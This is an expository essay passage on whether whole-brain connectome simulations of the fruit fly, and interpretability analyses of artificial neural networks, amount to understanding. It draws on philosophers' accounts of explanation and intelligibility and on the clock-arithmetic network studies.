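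A resting neuron therefore fires when v rises by 7 mV. A spike that arrives through 100 excitatory synapses adds 27.5 mV to g, but g fades so quickly that v rises by only about 4.3 mV. Two such spikes arriving together raise v by about 8.7 mV, so the neuron fires. The model's neurons have no branches and no different types of ion channel, and they never fire without input. Yet the model predicted which neurons drive feeding and grooming, and experiments confirmed most of the predictions.

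Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, ran Shiu's model, which has roughly 140,000 neurons, on 12 Intel chips designed to pass spikes between many small units. In a test, they stimulated about 20 neurons that respond to sugar, which activated a few hundred others. The firing rates were similar to those in simulations on ordinary computers, and the new version ran orders of magnitude faster. The researchers compared their simulation with other simulations and not with flies, so they showed that the model can run faster but did not add to what was learned from it about feeding.

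Other researchers train a model to produce behaviour. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) builds the connectome into a controller that learns to move a simulated fly's body. This can show that the wiring is good enough for the task, but training may make up for whatever the wiring lacks. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) cites an example in which researchers connected a worm's connectome to a fly's body through a trained decoder, and the body walked like a fly.

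The same doubt applies to popular demonstrations from September 2026 in which a fly connectome seemed to play video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) found that most of the demonstrations whose source he could examine had no full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber demonstration's creator acknowledged that it was overtrained on one piece of music and did not work on others.

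### A model with nothing trained

Minnick and colleagues avoided this problem by not training their model. They used a connectome covering the brain and nerve cord of one female fly, with 172,433 neurons and 35.7 million synapses, and kept all of Shiu's equations and parameters. But Shiu and colleagues had fitted one of those parameters, choosing 0.275 mV per synapse so that sugar would activate the neuron that extends the fly's proboscis, its feeding tube.

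They first tested 15 pathways whose role in real flies is known. For a pathway to pass, its signal had to reach the target in the original network but not in a rewired one, where every neuron kept its number of connections and was given random partners. The result also had to meet a criterion for the fly's behaviour that they had written down beforehand. Seven pathways passed. In one, sugar activated the proboscis neuron, which is weak evidence given how Shiu had set the synapses. In another, a bitter taste suppressed this response, an effect nobody had fitted the model to produce.

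Two of the passes, for neurons that steer a walking fly, are less convincing. They count as passes because stimulating the neurons on one side increased the activity of the leg neurons on that side. But in the simulated body this turns the fly away from that side, while a real fly turns towards it. One of these neurons steers real flies by shortening the strides on its own side. The simulated network is silent without input, so it has no activity for this neuron to reduce.

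The failures were often more instructive. When an object looms towards a fly, a large neuron called the giant fibre activates a motor neuron and the fly jumps. In the model, the giant fibre fired but the motor neuron did not. In real flies, an electrical junction also connects these two cells, but the connectome does not record it. When the researchers manually added a connection equivalent to 104 synapses on each side, the motor neuron responded. This repair did reflect understanding, because the researchers knew what was missing and why adding it should help.

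They then put the network in a simulated body. Smells and looming objects set the firing rates of the sensory neurons, and the leg neurons set the size of the strides. A hand-written rule made the fly turn. It took the direction from the difference in smell between the left and right sides, and multiplied this by the *valence*. In the mushroom body, a part of the brain involved in learning about smells, some output neurons favour approach and others favour avoidance. The valence is the activity of the first group minus that of the second. The network therefore determined only how strongly the fly turned towards or away from a smell, not which side the smell was on.

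Twenty simulated flies searched for 32 sources of odour, spread over nine arenas with walls:

| | Average number of sources reached |
|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 30.25 |
| Random partners | 5.80 |
| Mushroom body disabled | 3.45 |
| Random walk, with no network | 2.20 |

Comparing the first two rows explains more than the first row alone, because it shows that the valence depends on which neurons connect to which, not just on how many connections each has. In another test, the researchers recorded the leg commands from each run and replayed them with the senses off, from a slightly different starting direction. These flies reached 2% of the sources, compared with 94% with the senses on, so the behaviour also depends on feedback.

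The model also has a part that one can replace without understanding it. In a smaller arena with three sources, flies with a disabled mushroom body reached none. When the researchers fixed the valence at 1.44, close to its normal value, the same flies reached all three. This single number replaced 4,608 neurons, but we can't learn from it how those neurons produce the valence.

A fixed valence would also be a poor substitute in a fly that learns. In another experiment, the researchers paired an odour with a punishment signal that weakened certain synapses in the mushroom body. The valence fell from 1.41 to −0.33, and none of 20 flies reached the source. If the valence had been fixed at 1.44, the flies would have kept walking towards the source.

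At first this learning depended little on the odour, because the simulated flies avoided the odour even if they had received the punishment signal without it. The researchers traced the fault to the cells whose synapses were supposed to change during learning. About 68% of these cells fired in response to any odour, compared with 5 to 10% in real flies, and nearly as many kept firing when there was no odour. Reducing the output of one class of excitatory neuron to 15% brought the share close to that in real flies, and the simulated flies then avoided the odour only after it had occurred together with the punishment signal. The simulation had reproduced the avoidance from the start, but the researchers had to experiment on the model to find out that the avoidance had the wrong cause.

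Wang-Chen and Ramdya (2026), in *The embodied brain*, describe two ways to use such simulations. Researchers can replay a recorded movement in a simulated body to estimate forces and muscle activity that are hard to measure, or they can test a hypothesis about the controller by simulating it and comparing the resulting behaviour with the animal's. Both uses depend on how realistic the simulation is, and many simulations still simplify the muscles and sense organs. Even for the worm *C. elegans*, *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) treats a recent simulation of brain, body and surroundings as a model of one kind of behaviour, not a digital copy of the nervous system.

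### What a person has to grasp

The clerk who simulates the 6502 on paper has a complete and correct description of it, but he does not understand why it gives 4 for 3 + 1. Philosophers disagree about what he lacks.

On Henk de Regt's account, the clerk lacks an intelligible theory, meaning one whose characteristic consequences a person can recognise without exact calculation. Chirimuuta asked the same of models in 2020. Someone who pictures a gas as moving molecules can see at once that heating it in a closed container will raise the pressure, because the molecules will hit the walls harder and more often. An engineer can reason about an adder in the same way. If somebody cuts a carry wire, she can tell immediately that sums that need that carry will be too small, whereas the clerk would have to work through the whole simulation again.

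As Thompson explains, De Regt distinguishes the feeling of understanding from two achievements: understanding a theory, which means being able to use it, and understanding a phenomenon, which requires an adequate explanation. He thinks that understanding a phenomenon requires understanding a theory. Whether people understand a theory depends on their skills, so the same theory can be intelligible to one group and not to another. For example, a gate diagram means little to someone who has never learned binary arithmetic.

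Being able to use a theory is not enough for understanding, because the theory may be wrong. An engineer could reason fluently about a circuit with a diagram of the wrong kind of adder. On Michael Strevens's account, she would not understand the circuit, because understanding a phenomenon requires grasping a correct explanation of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) adopt a similar view for artificial networks in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

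Kareem Khalifa also ties understanding to correct explanations, but treats it as a matter of degree. On his account, people have a little understanding once they correctly believe that one thing explains another. They understand better if they know more of the explanations and how these fit together, or if their knowledge is more like that of scientists who have tested an explanation against its rivals. A programmer may know that a 6502 gives 0 for 255 + 1 because the result has room for only eight binary digits. A chip designer knows this and can also follow the carry through the gates. Khalifa can say that both understand the result, but that the designer understands it better.

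This fits engineers well, since hardly any of them understand a chip at every level, from its silicon to its programs. It also fits the clerk, who understands many small events because he knows why each wire went low or high, but does not know how those events combine into a sum.

De Regt's criterion is still useful as a check. A student might recite the correct explanation of an adder without knowing what cutting a wire would do. Khalifa argues that whatever is right in accounts like De Regt's is already part of knowing an explanation. If so, the student does not know the explanation properly, and asking about the wire is a good way to find out.

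Chirimuuta's position has changed since 2020. In *Mazviita Chirimuuta's The Brain Abstracted*, a review of her later book, Burnston (2024) reports that she now suggests understanding might not require an intelligible model, and that predictive knowledge of observable patterns could be enough. The clerk is a problem for this proposal because he predicts the chip's behavior perfectly. Burnston objects, much as Crook and Kästner did, that researchers may yet find simpler descriptions of trained networks.

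### Networks in which everything is readable

Researchers know even more about an artificial neural network than about the simulated 6502. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) notes that they know every connection, the behaviour of every unit, the learning rule and every training example. But what it would mean to understand the network remains an open question.

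Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording argue in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) that people can understand only what they can describe compactly, in roughly the length of a textbook. A few rules are enough to play noughts and crosses perfectly, but no short list of rules produces strong play at Go. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. Lillicrap and Kording therefore think a network is far easier to understand through the code that trains it than through its trained weights. They conjecture that the same is true of brains, and that the rules of development and learning are simpler than what they produce.

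The training code alone does not explain a network's ability. If a programmer runs the same code on pictures of tumours instead of animals, the resulting network has a different ability. The code and the pictures together explain how a network came to recognise cats. Philosophers call this an *etiological* explanation. But explaining how the finished network tells a cat from a dog would take a *constitutive* explanation, which describes what the network's parts do.

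Thompson thinks Lillicrap and Kording are concerned with whether people can use a theory, not with whether it explains. An explanation sent by aliens could be true even if no human could follow it. She therefore treats intelligibility as a constraint on the search for explanations, not as its main goal, and expects networks to become more intelligible as researchers develop better concepts for them. She is right that the truth of an explanation does not depend on us, but the aliens' explanation would not improve anyone's understanding until somebody could follow it.

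Compactness is not enough either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that a compressed zip file does not obviously give more understanding than the original. They set four conditions for a mechanistic explanation of a network:

- It must be about the network itself, not the larger software system that uses it.
- It must refer to things that are really in the network, not to convenient fictions.
- It must follow the causes step by step from input to output, without gaps.
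- It must be possible to show that it is false.

They also distinguish two ways an explanation can match a network. It is *behaviourally faithful* if it gives the same outputs as the network, and *explanatorily faithful* if its intermediate steps also match what happens in each layer.

The difference matters for networks that do clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 is 2. One method is to turn each number into an angle and add the angles: 270° + 150° = 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, or 2 o'clock. Another is to find the point halfway between the two numbers on the dial, which lies in the direction of 7, and double the 7 to get 14, or 2 o'clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that small networks trained on this kind of arithmetic can use either method. An explanation based on adding angles would be behaviourally faithful to both kinds of network, but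 explanatorily faithful only to the kind that adds angles.

The two explanations can be tested against each other. When the two numbers are almost opposite each other on the dial, the halfway point is close to the centre, so its direction is hard to make out. A network that uses the second method should therefore give a weaker signal for the right answer in these cases, and Zhong and colleagues found that it does.

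Clock arithmetic is a very small task. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls research on the insides of language models "pre-paradigmatic", because it has many intriguing results but little agreement on a framework. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that the whole approach rests on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise to new data, which they call the *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*. The 6502 offers little support for this conjecture. The chip's organisation is easy to follow partly because people had to design it, but training doesn't require a network to be easy to follow.
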